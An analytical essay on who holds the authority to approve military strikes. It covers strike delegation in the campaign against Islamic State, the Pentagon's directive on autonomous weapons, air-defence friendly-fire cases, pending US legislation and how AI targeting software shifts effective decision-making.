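Two days after the withdrawal, the captain's surveillance drone finds a truck-mounted enemy rocket launcher reloading beside a farmhouse across the river. It is not about to fire at anyone, so self-defence does not apply. A trained analyst estimates that a strike with one loitering munition would kill two civilians. Crews like this usually leave quickly, so allowing for the munition's flight time, somebody has thirteen minutes to decide whether to strike.

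The army could have delegated this decision in three ways. It could have reserved any strike expected to kill a civilian for the general who commands the whole front. It could have let brigade commanders approve strikes expected to kill up to three civilians. Or it could have extended that authority to captains when the target was a rocket launcher.

| Who approves | Time for the request to arrive | Time left to decide | What that person knows | What that person probably doesn't know |
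|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nine minutes | Four minutes | The whole front, the advice of lawyers and targeting staff, and a truce under negotiation so that villagers can leave | Anything about the farm beyond the summary and a few seconds of video |
| Brigade commander | Four minutes | Nine minutes | Which battalion the rockets have been hitting, and whether artillery could hit the truck later on an empty road | The truce talks, and who has been coming and going at the farm |
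| Captain | None | Thirteen minutes | Two days of video of the farm, including six people who went in this morning | The truce talks, and the artillery's other tasks |

The same munition and the same estimate could lead to different decisions. The general might refuse because two dead farmers could end the truce talks. The brigade commander might wait for the truck to reach the road. The captain, who saw six people arrive, should realise that the estimate, which is based on a housing table, is too low, and might hold back. A less careful captain might trust the estimate and fire because the rockets threaten soldiers nearby.

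A higher rank does not guarantee a more careful decision. With four minutes left, the general will rely on the staff's summary, which may not mention the six people. But the general does have a lawyer in the room, knows about the talks, and is at some distance from the danger. To get the best decision, the army would have to send the captain's information up to the general or the general's information down to the captain, and thirteen minutes limits how much it can send.

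If the truck turned its rockets on the drone company, the captain could attack it in self-defence under all three arrangements.

### Mosul, 2016 and 2017

The American-led coalition against Islamic State moved strike approval down to lower-ranking commanders. Until late 2015, nearly all American strikes in Iraq and Syria that put civilians at risk needed approval from the four-star head of Central Command in Tampa, Florida. By April 2016, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the three-star commander of the campaign, made some of these decisions and officers below him made others, according to Military Times' *New rules in place for risking civilian casualties in Iraq* (2016). The riskiest strikes could still go to Central Command for approval.

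Colonel Steve Warren, spokesman for the campaign against IS, said the level of approval a strike needed depended on "how many civilians we believe are potentially at risk". The New Arab's *US relax rules on bombing IS in civilian areas* describes the scale used to rate this risk, on which a target scored zero if a strike had no chance of hitting a civilian. Warren said superiors also delegated by type of target. After seeing enough requests to hit oil trucks, for example, they might tell the lower headquarters to stop asking for approval.

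The rules changed again during the battle for Mosul. On 26 December 2016 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, by then the coalition commander, issued a directive that sent more advisers forward with Iraqi units. Some could now call in air strikes without going through a strike cell, the headquarters team that had handled such requests. Military Times' *U.S. changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017) describes a case in a village south of the city. An Iraqi brigadier general whose division was under mortar fire rang his American adviser, Lieutenant Colonel James Browning, on a cheap mobile phone. Browning then phoned colleagues at a nearby base and asked them to find the mortar from the air and destroy it. He said that earlier such a request "would have gone through a whole bureaucracy and through Baghdad".

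The earlier change altered who could accept a risk to civilians, while the December directive shortened the process for a soldier under fire to get air support. Neither change required a new aircraft or bomb. It is not clear whether Browning's new powers included approving a strike that he expected to kill civilians, because the limits on advisers at his level are not public.

Officers defended the changes, citing speed and local knowledge. Warren argued that mobile targets might be within reach only briefly. Browning told Stars and Stripes (*Iraqi forces grateful for US support in Islamic State fight*) that an Iraqi general could now combine intelligence, approval and his own view of the enemy and nearby civilians. Iraqi forces advanced faster after December, and coalition officials partly credited the directive.

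Civilian deaths then rose. In March 2017 Townsend acknowledged "a fair chance" that an American strike had killed civilians in western Mosul (The Washington Times, 2017). He denied that the new rules had contributed to the rise in casualties, and called them "relatively minor adjustments" that Central Command had approved. Airwars, a monitoring group in London, estimated that coalition strikes in Iraq and Syria killed as many as 1,062 civilians in August 2017 alone, according to Time. That estimate is weak evidence about Mosul, which Iraqi forces had retaken in July.

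The evidence does not show whether delegation caused more deaths. The fighting had also moved into the crowded western half of the city, the pace of operations had increased, and Townsend blamed Islamic State for putting civilians in danger. It is also unclear whether delegation sped up the advance, because Iraqi units had more advisers and closer support as well. The coalition had no reliable baseline for civilian deaths. By April 2016 it had dropped more than 40,000 bombs and acknowledged killing at least 26 civilians, a toll that outside experts thought far too low. Its figures were therefore a poor test of Warren's prediction that faster approval "does not translate to more civilian casualties".

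Critics also blamed Donald Trump, who took office in January 2017, but Pentagon officials denied that he had changed the rules. Both the 2016 delegation and the December directive came in Barack Obama's last year as president.

### Strikes outside war zones

The authority to approve American strikes outside conventional battlefields has shifted with each change of president. A leaked study of drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 lists seven decision-makers, including the president, who all had to approve a strike. They needed two independent kinds of intelligence that the target belonged to a terrorist organisation approved as a target, and a forecast of minimal civilian casualties. Donald Trump loosened control in his first term, and Joe Biden tightened it again.

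At a meeting in Germany with the leaders of US Africa Command in February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that again loosened the rules on strikes, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth confirmed the report on 28 February by posting the story with the word "Correct". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reported that commanders could order strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington. The new rules applied to "high-ranking" officers and to targets already designated as terrorists by the government, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). Officials did not give a minimum rank, and it was unclear whether commands outside Africa had received the same directive.

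Military leaders had complained that the White House took too long to decide on time-sensitive targets. Brian Hughes, the National Security Council spokesman, told the Washington Examiner (*Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*, 2025) that the administration would not let "Biden-era bureaucracy" stop soldiers doing their job. A senior defence official told CBS News that the simpler process could weaken terrorist groups faster, but also expected more flawed decisions and more risk to civilians. None of these reports gives figures on harm under the new rules, so they don't show how that trade-off turned out.

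Other decisions that year and the next removed checks that might have limited the risk. Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, saying he wanted no "roadblocks" to the president's orders. He also abolished teams that worked to reduce civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026). The United States had helped to found a multinational group on protecting civilians, but no American delegation attended the group's September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

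These cuts matter because delegation works best with support from above. A colonel who can call a good lawyer and a trained analyst may make a better decision than a president who sees one page about a village in Somalia. Without them, the colonel has to use a general's authority without a general's staff. In 2025 Hegseth described the old system as "stupid rules of engagement" that tied soldiers' hands. Just Security replied that he had judged the rules from the viewpoint of a junior officer, who sees what they permit and prohibit but not the strategy behind them. Both may be partly right, because rules can be too slow for the person facing the target and still exist for a good reason that person doesn't know.

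The argument for delegation is strongest for familiar targets that are exposed only briefly, such as oil trucks on a known smuggling road. A superior who has already approved fifty similar strikes adds little by reviewing another. The argument is weaker for a named suspect outside a war zone, where analysts may have followed the person for weeks and the main uncertainty is whether they have the right one. Waiting a few more hours for a superior's review would often do little harm in such cases. Yet the 2025 directive gave commanders more latitude in choosing whom to target.

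### When the rules change but the weapon does not

In all these cases, the people who could approve a strike changed while the weapons stayed the same. The same can happen with AI, as it did at the river when jamming shifted the authority to approve strikes from the brigade commander to the captain. A single message can change the rules without leaving any record in the software. Israel also gave lower-ranking officers more authority to approve strikes in October 2023, while it was using software to recommend targets. An air-defence crew can change the human role by switching modes, but its superiors' rules still determine who may order the switch.

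Changes to the rules of engagement can alter who may authorize a strike, so a government's accurate description of its human control over a weapon could be wrong a week later. Outsiders may not notice, because the current rules are usually secret. Officials who test a weapon also cannot know which rank will be using it in three years. They may have assumed it would be used by a brigade staff with lawyers, when the eventual user is a captain in the field.

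Some existing rules become ambiguous when a machine identifies the target. The handbook's visual-identification rule dates from 2009 and presumably refers to human sight. A commander could read it as forbidding the river munitions to attack unless the corporal looks at the target first, or could argue that a camera and recognition software count as visual means. The handbook also forbids unobserved indirect fire, roughly shelling a place that nobody is watching, unless a rule permits it. Sending a munition beyond radio range to look for tanks is quite similar. An army that wants a person to identify every target would need to say so explicitly in its rules.

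Software can also influence who decides without anyone amending the rules. The Joint Chiefs were already overseeing automated tools for collateral damage estimates in 2015. If brigade commanders may approve strikes with up to three expected deaths, and an update to such a tool raised the estimate for the farmhouse from two to four, the decision would go to the general. An update that lowered estimates would send decisions to lower-ranking commanders, perhaps for hundreds of strikes, and the engineers who wrote it might not know that a threshold existed. Anyone checking which humans exercise judgment would have to examine the estimates as well as the thresholds.

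Changes in the rules also take time to reach everyone. American staffs have to make sure that the whole force is using the latest numbered message. A captain who misses one can still hear about the change by radio and call off an attack. But if the general reserves the authority to approve all strikes within a kilometre of the village at midnight, a munition launched ten minutes earlier will still have its old settings. Without a working link or a built-in means of recall, it may carry out an attack that nobody on the ground has the authority to approve any longer.

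## How human decisions are fixed before an autonomous weapon fires

Once a munition has lost its radio link, any human judgment behind its attacks comes from people who acted earlier, some of them years earlier and far from the war. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons assigns much of that judgment to particular offices, but it becomes vague at about the point where a soldier receives the weapon.

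### Who takes each decision

The armed services write the requirement for a weapon and manage its design, which determines what the weapon can recognise and whether anyone can recall it. Testers first check that the weapon works as built, and later that trained troops can use it in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it. Once senior officials have approved the weapon, the remaining decisions are the ones in the river crossing example, from the rules of engagement to the chance to abort. The settings the captain chose there are engagement limits, which are bounds on target type, area, duration and number of attacks.

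| Decision | Who normally takes it in the American forces | What the directive fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The services or special operations command, with a contractor | The responsible offices and the features required |
| Testing | The services, under standards from the Pentagon's test director | The responsible offices and the kinds of test |
| Approval to develop and to field | Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The exact posts |
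| Training | The services, which certify operators | The responsible offices |
| Rules of engagement | The defense secretary, combatant commanders and the levels below them | Only that users must follow the rules |
| Engagement limits | The unit's commander and staff | Only that attacks must match "commander and operator intentions" |
| Activation | An operator, on a commander's order | A clear procedure, but no post or rank |
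| Supervision and abort | The operator, if the link holds | A clear procedure, but no post or rank |

There is a good reason the directive does not set a minimum rank for activating a weapon. It is mainly about developing and buying weapons, and the authority to strike belongs in the rules of engagement, which commanders can change quickly. A directive that reserved activation for colonels would override those rules in every war. But without a minimum rank, a military would comply whether a general or a corporal activated every munition.

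### What the directive requires of commanders and operators

The Department of Defense requires contractors and the military services to build weapons that "allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. This requirement applies to the weapon's design, so a weapon with a clear screen and a working abort control could meet it even if the operator never looked at the screen.

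A separate paragraph of the directive requires people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. At the river, that plausibly covers the battalion commander who passed on the order, the captain who chose the settings and the corporal who launched. The directive does not divide this duty among them, so the captain might assume that the battalion had checked for ambulances, while the battalion assumed that the captain would.

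The glossary defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but has no entry for "commander" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase "commanders and operators" could mean that each of them must be able to exercise judgment, or that the two together must exercise enough. If a major programs a munition and a private only launches it, the weapon would meet the second requirement but might not meet the first.

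Some requirements are much firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its users' intentions, or else break off or ask an operator before continuing. An American weapon therefore would not be allowed to behave like the ambulance vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues imagined, which exceeded its commander's limit when the radio failed. A weapon's controls must also show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's.

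The officials who review a weapon also have to consider who will use it. Before development, they must verify that people will be able to exercise judgment in "the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Before fielding, they must verify that the controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated this ability. The directive requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. That list does not include a change of user, such as from a brigade staff to a captain. Combatant commanders must use weapons consistently with their testing, training and doctrine. This requirement might cover a change of user, but only if the doctrine specified a rank.

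### Which weapons need senior review

Three officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

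Four groups of weapons skip this senior review, though they still go through ordinary procurement, testing and legal checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again against equipment;
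- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the four-legged robot. He worried that "uncrewed vehicle" covers everything from a submarine-hunting drone to a robot dog, which carry very different risks. The limit to equipment also protects people less than it seems to, because equipment includes aircraft, which usually have people in them.

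The river munitions would need senior review because they target vehicles on a far bank rather than defend against an incoming attack. They would not need it if the manufacturer removed the autonomous mode and made the corporal approve every target. In principle, an army cannot use this exemption to introduce an autonomous weapon without senior review, because combatant commanders must make sure that nobody modifies or uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption without the senior officials' approval.

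The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive also does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or software that is not part of a weapon. A company that closed the ford with mines would therefore need no review, even though a mine cannot tell a tank from an ambulance either. It is hard to know how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who declined to discuss the review process for "any particular weapon system".

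Nothing in the directive requires a person to approve each attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite such a rule anyway. His reading deserves weight because he ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, and the text supports it. The American definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That role determines which review a weapon gets, but not whether the Pentagon may field it.

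### A worked estimate of what the limits decide

A captain who draws a box on a map and sets a timer may not seem to be making a decision about civilians. A simple estimate with invented figures shows otherwise. Suppose that 60 vehicles an hour that are not targets come into view of a group of munitions, which search for two hours, and that the software mistakes 0.5 per cent of these vehicles for tanks. The expected number of wrongful attacks, in the sense of attacks on something that isn't a target, is

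60 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.6.

If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is about 45 per cent.

| Settings | Non-target vehicles seen | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, one road, 0.5% error | 120 | 0.6 | 45% |
| One hour | 60 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Two hours, with a second road just as busy | 240 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Two hours, one road, 0.25% error | 120 | 0.3 | 26% |

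Halving the search time reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks as much as halving the software's error rate. The captain can shorten the search with a keystroke, while engineers might need years to halve the error rate. The captain at the river allowed forty minutes. At this rate of traffic, 40 vehicles would come into view in that time, and the expected number of wrongful attacks would be 0.2.

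The captain also limited the munitions to four attacks. At the error rate assumed here, that cap makes almost no difference to the average, because five or more errors would occur less than once in 2,000 such searches. The cap matters when the assumed rate is wrong. If a medical unit with twenty ambulances drives past and the software misidentifies every one as a tank, a swarm of thirty munitions could destroy them all, but the cap would limit the loss to four. Software errors tend to cluster like this because whatever causes the software to misidentify one vehicle will cause it to misidentify the next one of the same type.

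The estimate also depends on whether any tanks are coming. If three tanks appear during the two hours and the munitions attack 90 per cent of them, there will be on average 2.7 correct attacks and 0.6 wrong ones, so about 18 per cent of the attacks will be mistakes. If no tanks appear, every attack will be a mistake. The brigade's intelligence staff know more than the captain about whether tanks are coming, which is a reason for them to have a say in the duration.

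Different people therefore control different factors in the calculation. Engineers and testers determine the error rate, though smoke, darkness or enemy decoys can make it much worse than it was in tests. The area and duration determine how many vehicles the software could misjudge, and the cap limits the damage. Whoever sets the area, duration and cap exercises much of the judgment over the attack, even without seeing any of the vehicles. The estimate leaves out many things, including the difference between hitting an empty tractor and hitting a bus.

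An army could divide authority over these settings by rank, as the coalition in Iraq divided authority over strikes by expected harm to civilians. A captain might be allowed to authorise an hour's search and four attacks on an empty stretch of river, but need the battalion's approval for a longer search or a busy road. The directive contains no such scale, although one would be easy to write. Diplomats at the UN have discussed similar limits on area and duration, but have not tied them to rank either.

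### Patriot's losses in 2003 and the Navy's Aegis practice

Air-defence crews have used such settings for decades. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the think tank Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note that the Pentagon fielded the Army's Patriot missiles and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun, in the 1980s. Both can detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any human.

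During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On the night of 22 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that Patriot's computer had wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were meant to fit such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a neighbouring battery for contact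 with headquarters. They believed that a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with too little on false alarms.

In this case people did decide to fire, and their rules of engagement let them do so in self-defence without asking anyone. But they had little information except a classification that engineers had written long before the war. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if they had waited.

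In the second case it is less clear that anyone decided to fire. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, describes it in his book *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a superior officer, meaning to prepare for an attack, ordered the crew to make their launchers ready. Because the system was in automatic firing mode, this was in effect an order to fire, and the system fired once the launchers were ready.

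In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's identification equipment had worked badly and that the parts of the air-defence network shared too little information. It also criticised the largely automatic way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. The board pointed out that with some sixty batteries operating, even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill somebody. It recommended more control by the operators, which required changes to software, displays and training.

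The Navy's Aegis system, which connects the radar, computers and missiles on its cruisers and destroyers, has modes ranging from one in which the crew take every step by hand to one in which the ship fires by itself at anything that meets set criteria. Scharre describes how crews write these criteria as rules, called doctrine, and can allow more automation against some kinds of threat than others. The captain must approve the doctrine, and crews test it before a deployment. They keep the fully automatic mode for attacks too large or fast for people to handle, and a physical switch can prevent any launch.

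On a Navy ship, the captain approves the criteria, chooses the mode and commands the people at the screens. With Patriot in 2003, the designers set the broad criteria, higher command set the self-defence rules, and a crew with a minute to decide chose whether to fire. The Navy's arrangement seems better, because a captain who knows which aircraft are nearby can tighten the criteria accordingly.

The comparison is not a fair test, though, because Patriot crews were working under an unusually crowded sky and a warship's captain is rarely cut off from the ship's own radar picture. Aegis ships have also shot down aircraft by mistake. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, and the captain gave permission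 to fire. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, but both aviators survived. Giving a senior officer control over the settings doesn't prevent disasters, but it does make it easier to find out who decided what.

Anti-missile systems operated by a supervising crew generally fall under the exemption for local defence, so a new Patriot might not need senior review. One reason to treat air defence leniently is that a ship that waits for permission to fire may sink. Sari (2026) adds that forces have so far used autonomous targeting mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. AI is now widening the range of targets and surroundings. Identifying targets will be harder on a road full of tractors and ambulances than in the air, where almost everything carries an identification device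 and experienced crews could still make these mistakes.

### What the critics want

In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, Brennan Deveraux makes the proposal that bears most directly on rank. He argues that the Pentagon has regulated the development of autonomous weapons but neglected their use. He thinks the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. In his view, a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. He quotes Joseph Chapa, formerly the Air Force's chief officer for AI ethics, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

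Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define appropriate judgment across the whole process and to give commanders at different echelons guidance for different situations. His framework has four parts:

- Certification would train the people who plan for or use these weapons, and put one organisation in charge of that training.
- Authority would specify what a commander must do before using one.
- Restrictions would limit targets and situations, mostly through a checklist for each operation instead of sweeping bans.
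- Accountability would require investigations of unintended attacks and a database of mishaps, similar to the one for aviation safety.

He compares the authority to launch with the authority to use other destructive munitions. He argues that if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, that planning supplies the judgment the launch requires. He also warns against keeping release authority at unnecessarily high levels.

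This is a sensible account of where judgment happens, and it would improve on the directive by making planners responsible for limits. But it makes the judgment depend on the staff. A brigade has a staff, while the drone company at the river has a captain and a few tired soldiers, with twenty minutes available. Deveraux's certification scheme could give the captain some of the staff's knowledge, but it would not provide a lawyer. His claim that a human is always in the loop would be true even of a munition that searched for a month, so it can't be used to tell good arrangements from bad ones without the restrictions he adds.

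He applies the framework to three kinds of mission: hunting important targets, protecting against missiles, and denying ground to the enemy. He notes that mines have long been used for the last of these. The river munitions serve much the same purpose, with the advantage that they stop after forty minutes.

Human Rights Watch criticises the directive from the opposite side. It wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control, and does not accept an internal policy that the Pentagon can revise or waive as a substitute. The advocacy group ARI (2026) made a similar complaint to the congressional armed services committees, calling the directive's reference to appropriate judgment "undefined" and warning that the Pentagon could rewrite the directive "with no vote in Congress". Deveraux and the campaigners agree that the wording is too vague, but he would use a clearer phrase to help soldiers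 employ these weapons, while Human Rights Watch would use it to stop them employing many.

Others think the problem starts with the definitions. In Just Security, Noah Tan argues for updating the American definitions rather than replacing them. The CSIS proposal goes further and would count the software behind a strike as a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn would treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They distinguish between the decision to begin an operation, the process of picking targets, and the use of a particular weapon.

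In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract terms that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the dispute was partly about the difference between what Anthropic meant by "fully autonomous weapons" and what the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems". Better definitions would mainly settle which weapons need which review, but they would not determine whether the captain should ask the battalion commander before setting the timer.

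### The ordered rewrite and the Senate's text

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One aim, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also makes commanders at every level personally accountable for its obligations. A revision along those lines could link activation to a level of command, which the 2023 version does not do, or it could just repeat the quoted phrase.

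The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public policy.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, objected to the speed. In a letter first reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States might lose its bases or overflight rights in another country after an accident, and he feared that an enemy could deliberately provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego (2026) asked what would happen if the revision limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

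On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would have to send its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which investigators could use as evidence. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

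The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Both can be correct, because the draft's effect on these weapons depends on how strictly the Pentagon interprets supervision.

Suppose the enemy jams the link to the river munitions. If the law requires that an operator be able to supervise throughout the attack, the munitions must break off as soon as the jamming starts. They can carry on if it requires only that the design allow supervision while the link works. Much of the draft follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), which requires operators to "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" weapons that behave unexpectedly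 or illegally. "Retain" favours the stricter reading, but people could still dispute how it applies to a weapon that nobody can reach by radio.

The Coons-Reed bill would also make the Pentagon sort weapons by how much human judgment they require. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), from which the committee also borrowed, would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Kelly's bill gives this responsibility to the same two groups as the directive, rather than to one person at the end of the chain.

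The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (July 2026), a bill, would come closer to specifying who decides by requiring procedures to "identify each human commander or operator responsible" when American forces use an autonomous weapon. The army could still give the decision to a corporal, but it would have to be able to identify that person. This seems the right approach for forces that delegate, because the rule applies to whoever has been given the authority.

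Horowitz and Kahn complain that the Senate draft contains dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation", which they attribute to misunderstandings about how much autonomy weapons already have. They have a point that rules written for one generation of technology can become outdated, but requirements to stop a weapon and to keep a record of its targets seem likely to stay useful longer than most. Testing may be a bigger problem, because the draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

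Congress had not enacted a final defence bill by 5 December 2026, so neither the Senate's definition nor the House committee's version is law. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill on 23 July. The House committee's version, which Liang calls sparer, would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and would give it more discretion than the Senate's.

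### What an Autonomous Warfare Command would decide

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters for drones and robots on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In July he had put a single manager in charge of the Pentagon's portfolio of unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A four-star officer would lead the new command. According to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October.

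The organisation's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", although its name suggests that it runs autonomous attacks. The memo's tasks concern career fields, purchasing powers and guidance to the forces, and none of them determines who may authorise a strike. The Senate draft, which the Senate Armed Services Committee says permits such a command, would give it responsibility for training, doctrine and "operational employment through other combatant commands". This probably means that the regional commanders would continue to direct the fighting.

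The command needs legislation for its full powers. The memo suggests that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Those authorities could include some over operations, but the memo does not mention any.

The new command would probably influence human judgment through the weapons and the training. Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of an armed service, and under the current directive the services design autonomous weapons, write the instructions for using them and certify the operators. Special operations command already does this for its own forces. The captain at the river would still receive authority from the brigade, but the new command might have chosen the munition's default search time and written the course that taught the captain when to change it.

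## How AI target recommendations change who decides

The river munitions picked their own targets within limits the captain had set. Most AI that armies now use in targeting is decision-support software, which leaves each approval to a person. Dorsey and Bo (2025) write in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that legal scholars have paid less attention to this software than to autonomous weapons.

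The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand support staff. Most of those staff presumably did routine work, but any of them might have noticed that a proposed target was a mistake, such as an ambulance.

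### From sensor data to an approval

Suppose the brigade at the river acquires such a system. Drones film the far bank overnight while receivers log radio transmissions. The software labels objects in the video and links them to signals and older reports. For example, it combines a blurred truck, a burst of radio traffic and a report from last week into a single record of a rocket launcher at a farmhouse. It then ranks the records by score and displays the highest with a suggested weapon for each. An officer approves or rejects each strike, or asks for more information.

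People can catch mistakes at every stage, but usually only by looking at something that the finished list leaves out.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person could examine | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels objects in the video | The video itself | A tractor can stay labelled as a launcher |
| Merging | Links the object to signals and older records | The date and origin of each record | An outdated report can make a wrong label look confirmed |
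| Ranking | Scores the records and sorts them | The scoring formula, and the records too low to appear | Nobody compares the top targets with the rest |
| Recommendation | Proposes a weapon and a time | The whole file, including who is nearby | The officer passes on the software's proposal |

Ranking is the hardest stage for the approving officer to check. For example, the software might rank targets by multiplying the probability that each label is correct by a value for that type of target and by the chance of hitting the target before it moves.

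| Target | Probability that the label is correct | Value | Chance of a hit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 0.70 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.50 |
| Supply truck | 0.95 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.42 |
| Radio vehicle | 0.80 | 6 | 0.7 | 3.36 |

Raising the value of radio vehicles from 6 to 7 increases the radio vehicle's score to 3.92 and moves it from last place to first. The person who makes that change might be a major at a higher headquarters or a contractor's engineer, and the officer who approves the strike may never learn of it. Nobody included civilians in the formula, so the six people who went into the farmhouse do not affect the launcher's score.

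The approving officer has formal authority, the right to approve or refuse a strike. Effective influence is how much a person's choices change what the army hits, and whoever set the value of a radio vehicle as a target has a good deal of it. An officer who approves everything on the list has almost no influence, despite having formal authority over every strike. A high approval rate doesn't prove that an officer has so little influence, since the recommendations may be good. A better sign is whether the officer rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

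Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a case in which aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building on the targeting screen. The commander can still refuse to bomb it but has no time to compare it with the buildings that the software did not highlight. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that discussion of how to verify targets has centred on human operators, particularly their time, knowledge and biases. These factors matter, but even a rested and sceptical operator mostly chooses from what is on the screen.

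Armies usually buy this software for speed. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day simulated battle in which an American squadron tested Maven software that gave real-time recommendations to the teams handling dynamic targets. One aim was to "reduce cognitive load". That could mean relieving officers of routine work, such as copying coordinates between systems, or of comparing targets, which is a large part of judgment.

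### Forty-three seconds

An officer who has to approve or reject 1,000 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, without a break, has about 43 seconds for each. If ten officers divide the same list, each has just over seven minutes per recommendation.

| Recommendations in a 12-hour shift | Approving officers | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 43 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
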